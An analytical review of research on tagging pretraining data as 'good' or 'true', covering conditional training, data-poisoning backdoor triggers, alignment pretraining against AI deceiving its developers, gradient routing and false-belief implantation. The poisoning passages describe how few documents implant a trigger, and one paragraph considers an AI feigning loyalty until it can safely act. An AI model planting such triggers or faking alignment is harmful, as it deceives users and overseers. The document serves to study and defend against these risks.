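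*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that the quality score was too coarse. When they recorded it to one decimal place instead of rounding it to a whole number, the average rose to 47.3. The rounded score had only three levels, all fairly high, because the corpus had already been filtered for educational text. A coarse tag might be more useful on a corpus with a wider range of quality. But a plain "good" is about as coarse as a tag can be, and nothing here suggests that it would make a model more capable by default.

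Whether tagging makes a model less capable depends on the method. On a set of language-understanding tasks, Korbak and colleagues' tagged models averaged 71.4 in the toxicity experiment and 72.5 in the one on personal information, compared with 72.1 for ordinary models in both. The feature channel reduced ability much more. Castillo and colleagues' 400M model scored 0.154 on a combined measure of ability, compared with 0.221 for the ordinary model of the same size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, it scored 20.8% and the ordinary model 30.0%. Their 3B model lost less ability, and the researchers attribute that loss to the many repetitions of its data. Repetition can't fully explain the gap at 400M, because both models trained on the same documents.

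### Why plentiful tags don't test scarce ones

The experiments differ in what they tagged, but in each, a missing tag meant something quite different from what it means in the running example.

| Tag | Text that received it | What a missing tag meant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Good" or "bad" | 99% of sentences | Researchers withheld it at random |
| Web address | Every document in the first 90% of training | Training was nearly over |
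| Harm warning | Every passage judged unsafe | The classifier had judged the text safe |
| 844 features | Every stretch of text | For one feature, little, but others were always present |
| Sparse "good" tag | 0.6% of documents | Nobody had judged the text |

The harm warning best shows how tagging the whole corpus differs from tagging a small share of it. The warning appears only on harmful text, just as the sparse tag appears only on good text. But the classifier had been run on every passage, so those without a warning had been classified as safe. The model could therefore learn from both kinds of text, whereas sparse tagging leaves 98% of the good documents unmarked among the bad ones.

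Korbak and colleagues also had far more tagged text than the running example, which has 6,000 tags and three million tagged tokens. At 25 tokens per sentence, their corpus contains about 130 million sentences, so even a tag reserved for the safest 5% appeared more than six million times, in front of some 166 million tokens. The closest test of partial tagging in these experiments came from Gao and colleagues, who kept only the most common addresses, covering 42% of the text, and replaced all others with "unknown". This reduced their one-point gain by about 0.3 points. The result is mildly encouraging, but 42% is 70 times the sparse tagged share, and each address they kept covered more than a thousand documents.

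A more basic problem is that a program can necessarily learn tags that a program wrote. Detoxify has about 124 million parameters, the same as the language models that learned from its tags, so we knew before the experiment that a network of that size could make the judgement. Nobody knows whether such a network can judge if advice is sound or if an account of a private meeting is true, and it may not be able to. More tags from Detoxify wouldn't settle that question.

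Machine-made tags can also carry far more information than a human verdict. Castillo and colleagues compute their features from the text that the model is about to predict. When they gave an earlier version of the 3B model the features of the correct answers, it scored 92% on MMLU because the features revealed the answers. A network can predict text much better by learning to use features that informative, but it would gain little or nothing from learning to use a "good" tag on one document in 167.

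Plentiful tags could still help a developer who has few real judgements. To steer towards a new concept without retraining their model, Castillo and colleagues took 144 short texts, half of which expressed the concept, and calculated which of the 844 features distinguished the two halves. A developer could do the same with a few dozen good and bad documents, and use them to set controls that the model already has. This requires some bad examples, which the 6,000 tags don't include, and it works only if the difference between good and bad shows up in the features. The features come from another language model's reading of the text, so the method can't capture a standard that leaves no trace there. The tests also used concepts such as rental services and mortgages, which are much easier to spot than good judgement.

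A fairly inexpensive experiment could test the effect of scarcity alone. It would repeat Korbak and colleagues' experiment without the "bad" tags and with most of the "good" ones deleted, so that only 0.6% of the text carried a tag. This would show how much the method degrades when the judgement is easy and only the labels are rare. A different scorer, or people, would have to grade the output. A second run could keep the same number of tags but take them all from formal documents, to measure the effect of selection as well.

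## How much effect does a small share of the training text have?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with sparse tags, so the evidence comes from related experiments. Some researchers labelled far more of the text. Others added a small amount of material other than tags, such as documents about how AI systems behave. A few hundred documents were enough to have an effect in some cases, while hundreds of millions of tokens did little in others, mostly because the models had very different things to learn.

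### Labels on half the text

The closest controlled test of partial labelling is Higuchi and colleagues' experiment with artificial grammars. Half of the training sentences were labelled, and the table shows how often the trained models finished an unlabelled sentence grammatically.

| Labels disclosed in training | 5-token opening | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
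| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Without a label, a model has to infer the grammar before it can continue the text correctly. It practises this only on unlabelled training sentences, so labelling half of the corpus halves the practice. To check this, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from each network's internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels, but did better than chance on the model trained with none. With openings of 50 to 100 tokens, the difference largely disappeared, because a long opening contains enough evidence to identify the grammar.

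This explanation is plausible but doesn't account for everything. Halving the practice is a mild change, so it's odd that accuracy would fall from 81% to zero. The average loss on the sixth token was also the same for all four kinds of model, at 0.887. Whatever the models had failed to infer barely affected their next-token predictions, yet it determined whether they could finish the sentence. The scores on very short openings may also be erratic. From a single token, models trained with one label averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 40 points, as would happen if one run in five got every sentence right and the other four got none.

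The result suggests that sparse tags do little harm, because a model trained with 99.4% of documents untagged keeps nearly all of its practice at judging text from context. It is much weaker evidence that sparse tags help, because the labels were free of errors and covered half the corpus, and the experiment didn't test how small that share could be. A developer should still check what a tagged model writes from short prompts, since the average loss would not have revealed this failure.

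### What 250 documents can do

Research on data poisoning covers far smaller shares. An attacker adds documents to the training text so that the model learns a hidden response to a trigger phrase. The trigger works much like a tag, since it is a rare string that changes what the model writes next without affecting its other behaviour.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 600 million to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then gave them the usual further training for chatbots. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens (about a million) was enough for the simplest behaviour, a switch to gibberish, to survive that further training. At 0.1%, three of the four behaviours they tried survived. The fourth required coherent answers to harmful requests, which the models hadn't learned to produce even before safety training. Zhang and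 colleagues suggest that this behaviour needs more examples.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, held the number of poisoned documents fixed and changed the size of the corpus. Their models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Models of every size learned the gibberish response from 250 poisoned documents, but not from 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Results were also similar when the two smallest models were trained on half or twice the usual amount of text.

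The same pattern held when the researchers taught a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, almost regardless of the share. In later fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

The running example has 6,000 tagged documents, 24 times the 250 that sufficed here. If a "good" tag were as easy to learn as these triggers, 6,000 would be plenty, probably even in a much larger corpus. So a tagged share of 0.6% is not too small in itself. But gibberish and German may be among the easiest responses to attach to a string, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also didn't test whether their triggers survive safety training.

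### Why a trigger is easier to learn than a value

The amount of information doesn't explain the difference. Suppose an English passage switches to German at a given point once in 10,000 times. A trigger that makes the switch certain then saves the model log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits per document, or about 3,300 bits over 250 documents. Each of the 6,000 "good" tags provides at most 1.74 bits, but together they provide up to 10,400 bits, about three times as much.

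The model has to learn very different things from those bits in the poisoned and the tagged documents. A model trained on web text can already write German and tell it apart from English. It only has to connect a string to that ability, and every poisoned document teaches the same connection. The tagged documents cover many subjects, and the model has to learn what they have in common. Several shared features may fit almost equally well, such as formality or careful editing. A model wouldn't confuse German with anything else after any reasonable number of examples, but 6,000 good documents could easily teach it a style instead of the intended values.

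A trigger can also succeed more easily than a "good" tag. The trigger works if the model writes any gibberish at all, whereas the tag has to work on subjects that no tagged document covers. The learned response can also be very specific. When Souly and colleagues tried strings that resembled the trigger, the model rarely switched language. Such specificity would be acceptable in a tag, because software can supply the exact string every time, but it shows that a model can learn a strong response without extending it to similar cases.

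Zhang and colleagues used no trigger for one of their four behaviours. They tried to make models favour one product over another, or answer a factual comparison wrongly, for every user. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the models shifted towards the planted answers, but much less than they had shifted towards gibberish. If the 100 comparisons shared those tokens equally, each got about a million, as much as the smallest dose that reliably produced gibberish. Other text in the corpus on the same subject can counteract a planted claim, but no other text contains a trigger like the one used for gibberish.

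### One per cent of text about AI

A small share of the training text can change a model's default behaviour considerably if the corpus contains little else on the subject. The best evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, which added documents about AI systems that face a serious choice, such as whether to deceive their developers, and choose well. These made up about 1% of the roughly 550 billion training tokens. The model then answered two-option questions that addressed it as an AI and presented similar choices. It picked the bad option 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% of the time with them. Removing text about AI from the corpus instead lowered the rate only to 31%.

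After identical further training for chat and safety, the model with the added documents picked the bad option 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 9% and 34%. Most of the effect therefore remained, though it shrank from 36 percentage points to between 22 and 24. The added documents also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points, including in models that received them only late in training.

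The added documents made up only 1% of the corpus, but that figure is misleading because a change in default behaviour depends on their share of the relevant text. A broad keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data as being about AI or hostile non-human intelligences, and presumably very little of that described an AI assistant deciding whether to deceive its developers. The added documents must therefore have made up most of what the model read on that subject. A "good" tag doesn't have this advantage, because it applies to every subject in the corpus.

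The documents also closely resembled the test questions. For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents on similar scenarios. They held back another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, and the rate on those fell just as sharply, from 40% to 6%. This rules out simple memorisation of the scenarios. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk, so the second set only partially tests whether good behaviour carries over to new situations.

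Other results in the paper suggest that the effect doesn't spread very far. The added documents hardly changed the models' scores on a standard personality test. They reduced some darker traits, such as manipulativeness, but further training removed most of that difference. They also didn't protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Fiction about well-behaved AI systems, added to the last stage of pretraining, had much less effect than the targeted documents. The researchers think the stories may contain too much plot and scenery, or that their models may have been too small to generalize from fiction.

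Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found both broad and narrow effects in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas almost disappeared, although advising and acting are different tasks. Documents explaining how Claude should behave and why also helped, as did stories about good AI systems. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but separate audits found no benefit. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) likewise wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It is therefore risky to judge sparse tags by a test that resembles the tagged documents.

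No test of this kind can answer a further objection, that a loyal AI and one only waiting for a safe moment to act would behave identically in most of these documents. If both predict the text equally well, training on it doesn't change their relative probability. The documents could include AI systems that pass up real opportunities to act for many years, which a pretender would be less likely to do. But the evidence from such documents would accumulate slowly, and answers to two-option questions wouldn't show whether adding them had worked.

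In a variant closer to tagging, the researchers used 28,872 stories in the last stage of pretraining, each with a virtuous character who had a special token for a name. They then told the model that it was this character. It chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did, though the targeted documents worked much better. The researchers read this as some evidence that a new token can acquire good associations. The evidence is weak, because they had also filtered text about AI out of that model's corpus, and filtering alone had lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%. The token also named a character in the text, whereas a value tag is a judgment of the text itself. The stories came to about 346 million tokens, more than 100 times the tagged text in the running example.

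### Early or late

The same paper tested the effect of changing when the documents about good AI systems appeared. The table gives the rate of bad choices before and after the further training for chat and safety.

| When the model read the documents | Tokens added | Before further training | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | None | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
| In the last 50 billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% |
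| In an extra billion tokens at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% |

Before further training, a tenth of the text had a larger effect if it came late. After further training, the model that had been given the documents throughout did best, but only slightly better than the one given them at the very end. Each figure comes from one trained model, so a difference of two points means little.

These rows differ in concentration as well as timing. The documents made up about 1% of the last 50 billion tokens but half of the extra billion used for the model in the last row. A developer with 6,000 tagged documents could match that concentration by saving them for the end of training and mixing them with an equal amount of untagged text. This final stage would be six million tokens long, which may be too short to introduce a new token, since Korbak and colleagues' models needed about 100 million tokens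 to recover from the introduction of tags late in training.

When Souly and colleagues stopped showing a model poisoned examples and continued with clean text, its response to the trigger slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the examples in, but they had too few cases to say why. They also found that each poisoned example had less effect when many were in the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each update. A model may need a certain number of separate updates to learn a response. If so, tagged documents should appear in many batches. Some should also come near the end of training, since later untagged text could weaken their effect.

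Sam and colleagues studied when to add safety data on a larger scale, in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data came from Maini and colleagues' work and included rewritten harmful text, refusals and, in one version, the harm tag. Sam's team added it at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Without it, the models trained only on text rated safe.

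A delayed start was often best for default safety, while an immediate start was best for steering with the harm tag. The model that read only safe text throughout was the least safe by default straight after pretraining. After unrelated training on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best default safety. Starting at the beginning also made it easier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the network's internal activity, especially in the version with the tag. But when an attacker searched for strings that would make the model comply, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted better than the one that started at the beginning, even with steering.

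Models that start earlier also get more safety material. A model that starts at 20% gets about four-fifths of the full amount, and one that starts at 60% gets two-fifths. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter as well because more material didn't consistently make models safer. That argument is reasonable for default safety, where smaller amounts often did better, but not for the main steering result, where the model that started first had also been trained on the most tags. The delayed models also began with a long stretch of purely safe text, which could have had its own effect. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many tags a model needs, though it does suggest that the best schedule for steering needn't be the best one for default behaviour.

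### Giving the labelled text its own parameters

All of these methods let the network store what it learns anywhere. Another approach uses the few available labels to control where in the network the learning happens. During training, a model computes a gradient for each parameter, which shows how to change that parameter to reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these gradients for labelled examples, so that those examples change only a chosen part of the network.

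In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined what it learned from predicting one word, "California", to a single number in its internal state across most of its layers. After training, that number was also associated with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which nobody had labelled. Increasing the number made the model write about California.

Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread to unlabelled text. Training on the labelled examples builds useful features in the chosen part of the network. Those features also become active on similar unlabelled examples and reduce the error there, so the rest of the network has less to learn. This only happens if the chosen part also helps process the unlabelled text. An alternative design with a separate module for the labelled text failed as soon as some labels were missing, because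 the unlabelled examples trained the main module instead.

The labels were sparsest in a simple grid game, where an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost and was supposed to prefer the diamond. The researchers sent what the agent learned about each object into a different module, then used only the diamond module. This worked to some extent even when only 1% of episodes were labeled with the object the agent had reached. At 5%, it did as well as ordinary methods with six times as much supervision. But the agent trained for 328 million steps in episodes of at most 32 steps, so even 1% was at least 100,000 labeled episodes. The labels also covered both objects, whereas the 6,000 tags mark only good text.

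In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method for language models. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. Stories labelled as Spanish updated only the reserved part. Some English stories were labelled too, and the model processed those with the reserved part switched off. All other stories trained the whole network. After training, they deleted the reserved part.

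When the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish with no restriction. After the deletion, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so less than 1% of what it could have learned from the unlabelled text had ended up outside the reserved part. This leak stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was smaller in larger models, although the largest in that comparison had only 64 million parameters. The researchers also measured gradients on unlabelled stories and found that those from Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved part, as absorption predicts.

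They then removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of performance on other subjects, their method removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did, probably because other articles also contain some biology. The penalty was equivalent to about 5% more computation. An attacker who retrained the model needed about 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

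For a developer with a few thousand harm tags, deleting part of the network has an advantage over conditioning because it changes the model's default behaviour, so it doesn't depend on users supplying a tag. The developer could also keep a copy of the original model for people who need to recognise harmful text. With "good" tags, the developer could try to strengthen the chosen part of the network instead, as with California.

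These experiments are very different from sparse value tagging. In the tests of leakage, at least 60% of the Spanish text had a label, compared with 2% of the good documents in the running example. A quarter of the English stories also had labels, while the example has no confirmed bad documents. Absorption also depends on features that labelled and unlabelled examples share. Vocabulary alone provides many such features for Spanish and biology, but sound advice on different subjects may share few features that distinguish it from bad advice.

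## Can truth tags change what a model believes?

Here, a model believes a claim if it answers and acts as though the claim were true, whatever its internal workings. A "true" tag would change beliefs only if it made the model rely more on tagged statements when answering later questions. It could instead change the model's style without changing the probability it gives to any claim.

Direct questions alone don't test well what a model believes, because a model can repeat a claim nearly every time without relying on it much. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the planted answer to a direct question at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same claims, they made the choice that fit the planted answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained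 on truthful documents.

### Random strings as truth tags

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) describes the most direct experiment on truth tags, which dates from 2023. The researchers gave random aliases to most of a set of 4,000 famous people, then trained Pythia-2.8B on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz is Cleopatra. The first string is the tag, six random characters whose meaning the model couldn't know in advance.

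| Tag | Stage one | Stage two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable string | 1,000 people, correct definitions, with questions | 320 new people, definitions only |
| Unreliable string | 1,000 people, wrong definitions, with questions | 320 new people, definitions only |
| New string | Not used | 320 new people, definitions only |

In stage one, the model also trained on five questions and answers about each alias, such as what xyz did for a living. The answers fitted the person named in the alias's definition if that definition followed the reliable string, but never if it followed the unreliable one. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them across documents. Stage two had no questions, so the string was the only hint about whether to rely on a new definition.

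The model later answered more questions correctly about new aliases defined with the reliable string than about those defined with the other string. The difference was small but persisted across 20 runs. During training, the model had predicted both kinds of definition equally well, so a developer who checked only how well it wrote tagged text would have missed the effect.

The string seems to have changed how the model learned, rather than serving as a label that it used later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's activity while it answered questions, and the classifiers couldn't identify which string had introduced an alias. They also found that training on a reliable definition tended to move the network's parameters in the same direction as training on the matching questions. They consider this only part of the explanation.

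### When the effect appears

The effect depended on how reliable the tags were. When each string came with correct definitions half of the time, the model ignored the strings. When the reliable string was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the wrong definitions that followed it than on the correct ones that followed the unreliable string. This happened even though the model had trained on five answers that contradicted each wrong definition. A mostly accurate truth tag could therefore make a model more likely to believe the false statements it marks as true.

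The effect was larger in larger models and first became noticeable at one billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can distinguish wrong definitions from correct ones only if it has already learned relevant facts, such as that Socrates didn't live in the UK. A much smaller network trained from scratch on a number puzzle also showed a weak effect, so pretraining on text isn't necessary.

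The effect also depended on word order, and was clear only when the person's name came last in the definition. When the alias came last, the model could hardly answer direct questions about the alias. This is similar to a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" after training on "A is B". A tagged sentence about what a drug does might therefore help with questions that name the drug, but not with questions that describe the effect and ask for the drug.

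Mixing the two stages gave an equally strong effect, which is encouraging for pretraining. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it almost disappeared when a single batch held the whole training set, though the model's answers were also worse overall in that case.

The most awkward result is that, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new string than on those with the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, and it didn't happen when they mixed the two stages. The two-stage experiment therefore shows that the model relied less on definitions with the unreliable string than on those with the reliable one, but not that the reliable string raised reliance above an ordinary level. The model may mainly have learned to discount definitions with the unreliable string, which would be a problem for sparse tagging because it supplies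 no "bad" tags.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of the main result, which is that the model infers a source is reliable because this would explain the other text it has trained on. A reliable source would then be one that agrees with the rest of the corpus. Krasheninnikov and colleagues themselves warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent.

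### Warnings with little effect

Although random strings can affect what a model absorbs, plain warnings are mostly no more effective. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training documents that opened with a notice that someone had inserted them to make language models believe something false. When asked, models easily recognised from the notice that the documents were false, but training on them still implanted the claims. Clear warnings weakened the effect only for the most outlandish claims. An instruction to pretend that the claims were true, however, largely prevented the model from absorbing them.

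*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that training a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make the model believe the claim. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the beliefs persisted when the documents repeated the denial many times or attributed the claim to an unreliable source. When the documents gave specific corrections, such as the name of the athlete who really won a race, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

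A likely reason for the difference is that the random strings affected how well the model could predict other training text. In stage one, relying on a wrong definition made the answers to other questions harder to predict. A warning on a false document has no such effect, because the model has to predict the same false sentences whether or not it relies on them later. Even the unreliable string gave only partial protection, since the wrong definitions it marked made the model slightly worse at the questions than having no definitions at all.

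*The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that models have similar trouble disregarding untrustworthy sources in a prompt, although the order in which they favour sources closely matches the researchers' ranking. The tests covered only simple questions and short summaries, with at most two relevant sources. Still, the results suggest that models often distinguish better sources from worse ones but make too little use of the distinction.

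A developer with few truth tags should therefore put them on statements that other documents in the corpus bear on. If nothing else in the corpus depends on a tagged claim, training on it is unlikely to teach the model to treat the tag as more than a style.

### Confidence markers

*It's All Training* (2026) tested certainty marks that a model writes itself. The researchers built SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Answers in SYNTH come with short reasoning notes that use symbols to mark individual claims as certain or uncertain. Models trained on SYNTH write such notes before they answer.

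The researchers asked four models about 500 subjects from those articles, then compared answers whose notes contained mostly "certain" symbols with answers whose notes contained mostly "uncertain" ones. The table gives the average share of statements in an answer that the Wikipedia article supported.

| Model size | Mostly certain | Mostly uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 million parameters | 17% | 17% |
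| 350 million | 35% | 25% |
| 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion, with 1 billion active at a time | 50% | 41% |

In the three larger models, the symbols helped predict accuracy, though the gap in accuracy between symbols didn't grow steadily with model size. Those models also made 15% to 20% fewer statements when their notes were mostly uncertain. The smallest model made slightly fewer statements too, but they were no more accurate.

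This is useful evidence that a model can learn to report how well it knows a subject, but not that a truth tag changes its beliefs. Familiarity with a subject could produce both the "certain" symbols and the accurate answer. To test whether the symbols have an effect, one would have to insert one by hand and see whether the answer changed. The closest experiment removed all the reasoning notes from the training data. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 9.1 points, while factual recall fell by only 0.5. The missing symbols may have contributed to the drop in truthfulness, but so may the loss of the other reasoning in the notes.

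### Recording claims as claims

Scientist AI, from Bengio and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero and several universities, is the fullest proposal for changing a model's beliefs through the form of its training text. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The predictor's training text would state only measurements, computations and proofs as plain facts. A conversion step would rewrite nearly everything else to state which source made the claim, where and when.

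A record that the Flat Earth Society published a page is true even if the page's claims are false, so the predictor can learn from it without treating the Earth as flat. In ordinary pretraining, a model has to predict the society's sentences as if it were writing them.

To judge the claim itself, the predictor uses a hidden variable, which is a quantity that nobody observes but that helps to explain what people do observe. Whenever a source claims x, the design requires "x is true" to be one of the possible explanations. The probability of the claim is then

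P(claim) = P(claim | x true) · P(x true) + P(claim | x false) · P(x false)

Suppose x has an even chance of being true, and a certain kind of source would assert it with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. One such assertion raises the probability of x to 75%. Three independent assertions raise it to 27/28, or about 96%. If two of the sources copied the third, the probability stays at 75%, so the predictor also has to infer which sources copied others.

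This design does much more than tag a small share of text as "true". It gives every recorded claim its own truth variable, which the predictor has to estimate during training. The plain facts resemble the few tagged positives in positive-unlabeled learning, and the recorded claims resemble the untagged text.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor might learn what the factual form means in physics but fail to apply it correctly to history or politics. Outside mathematics and formal science, almost all training text would consist of recorded claims, so the predictor would seldom see plain facts in those subjects.

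Bengio and colleagues reply that the truth variables give the predictor practice with the factual form in every field, even where no plain facts are available. This assumes that facts usually explain claims better than other claims do. A single fact about a chemical compound can account for laboratory reports, textbook entries and news stories in several languages, whereas a model without it has to explain each separately. The reply also assumes that, with enough data, the predictor will interpret factual statements as intended, even in unfamiliar fields. They argue that a wrong interpretation would eventually conflict with paraphrases, contradictions and measurements.

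Both assumptions are plausible, but Bengio and colleagues say they still need testing, and their paper reports no experiments. They suggest comparing a predictor's answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about somebody's claim. The results on warnings give some reason for doubt, since ordinary models absorbed claims even when the text attributed them to an unreliable source. Scientist AI might avoid this failure because it would use a different training objective and wouldn't start from an existing language model, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

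The conversion step is also unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues list requirements for it but give no algorithm. Sorting text into facts and claims is harder than those requirements suggest. One of their examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which is a conclusion from many observations rather than a single measurement. Yet elsewhere they say that scientific theories should count as claims, so that the predictor isn't forced to accept the current consensus. Whoever builds the converter must decide which well-established conclusions count as facts. If those decisions follow expert opinion, the factual form may come to mean that experts accept a statement.

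### True, or accepted by experts?

The same problem affects simple truth tags. Suppose that each document in the running example makes one claim, and that good now means true.

| | Experts accept it | Experts don't accept it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True claims | 280,000 | 20,000 | 300,000 |
| False claims | 15,000 | 685,000 | 700,000 |

The claims that experts don't accept include many they have never considered. What 6,000 tags can teach depends on how taggers choose them.

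| What taggers do | True and accepted | True but not accepted | False but accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verify a random sample and tag what is true | 5,600 | 400 | 0 |
| Verify only accepted claims and tag what is true | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Tag accepted claims without verifying them | 5,695 | 0 | 305 |

The tags fit "true" better than "accepted by experts" only in the first row. In the second, every tagged claim fits both readings. Neither reading would fit perfectly for a model that could already recognise the exceptions, because nobody tagged any of the 20,000 unaccepted truths or the 15,000 accepted errors. The best fit would be "true and accepted", which excludes every truth that experts don't accept.

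The third row is probably the most realistic, because most people check a claim by looking it up. In this case, the tags match "accepted by experts" perfectly but match "true" only imperfectly. Adding more tags would make this worse. If the tags were a random sample of true claims, the chance that 100 tagged claims would all be accepted by experts is about 1 in 1,000, and with 6,000 it is practically zero. A capable learner should therefore conclude that the tag means expert acceptance.

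Cases where truth and expert opinion differ would help, but they are hard to find. Geologists long rejected the correct idea that continents move, but tagging it as true today doesn't separate the two readings, because geologists now accept it. A developer could instead tag new computations, such as the product of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before. This rules out the reading "experts have said so", but not "experts would agree if they checked". The second reading differs from "true" only where experts can't check, which is where a truth tag would be most valuable.

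Scientist AI has an advantage here because it represents "x is true" and "experts accept x" as separate statements. Suppose again that x has an even chance of being true, and that experts accept 95% of true claims of this kind and 5% of false ones. Their acceptance raises the probability of x to 95%. If a thousand textbooks then repeat x because experts accept it, the probability should stay at 95%, as it did with the copied sources. A predictor that treated "x is true" as if it meant "experts accept x" would instead be almost certain of x.

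Measurements can expose this mistake if they contradict the consensus and appear in the corpus. A field without measurements has no such check, and the predictor has to carry over the meaning of "true" from elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly solve the related problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents rather than what a person would say. They offer no guarantee that the predictor would find moral truths, if any exist.

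### Truth directions

When a tag fits two readings, a model may well learn the reading "true" if it already separates true statements from false ones and can associate the tag with that distinction. Researchers have looked for a truth direction, a pattern in a network's internal activity that differs between true and false statements. They usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) cites several studies in which such probes detected a model asserting something it internally represented as false.

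Their own experiment shows that a tag can change this internal signal. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on documents that treated false statements as true. Each document followed a "facts" tag containing the false statement. They then put new false statements in the tag and asked the model questions. They counted a response as belief only if it relied on the statement and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of responses counted as belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 statements and 86% after training on 10,000.

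Sutradhar and Roger used at least 200 documents per statement, so even the 100 statements took about 20,000 tagged documents, more than three times as many as in the running example. The beliefs were also weaker than those from training directly on a false statement, and the model was more likely to give them up when a user challenged it.

The researchers translated the activity of the model's middle layers into words. When the original model processed a false statement in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up strongly. After training, these words almost disappeared. A model trained directly on one false statement lost this signal for that statement but kept it for others.

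These results make "true" a more natural interpretation of the tags than the tags alone would suggest. The original model already had an internal signal for falsehood, and training connected the tag to it. But the signal followed what the model had learned to accept, even when that was false. The model would probably treat an error repeated in every textbook as true, so a tag connected to this signal might still fail to separate truth from expert opinion. In this experiment, the tag came to mean "treat this as true" because the training documents treated tagged statements as true.

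Probes can't show whether a model represents truth or expert opinion if researchers train them on statements whose truth everyone accepts, because the labels, like the tags, fit both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a method by Burns and colleagues that uses no labels and instead looks for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. A feature that tracks expert opinion would also fit this pattern, because experts rarely accept both.

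The distinction may also be weakest where a tag would be most useful. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested true and false statements alongside fictional ones, which models have probably seen in training, and invented ones, which they haven't. Models' beliefs were more stable on familiar material. An account of a private meeting is unfamiliar, so a model would have little stable belief for a truth tag to draw on.
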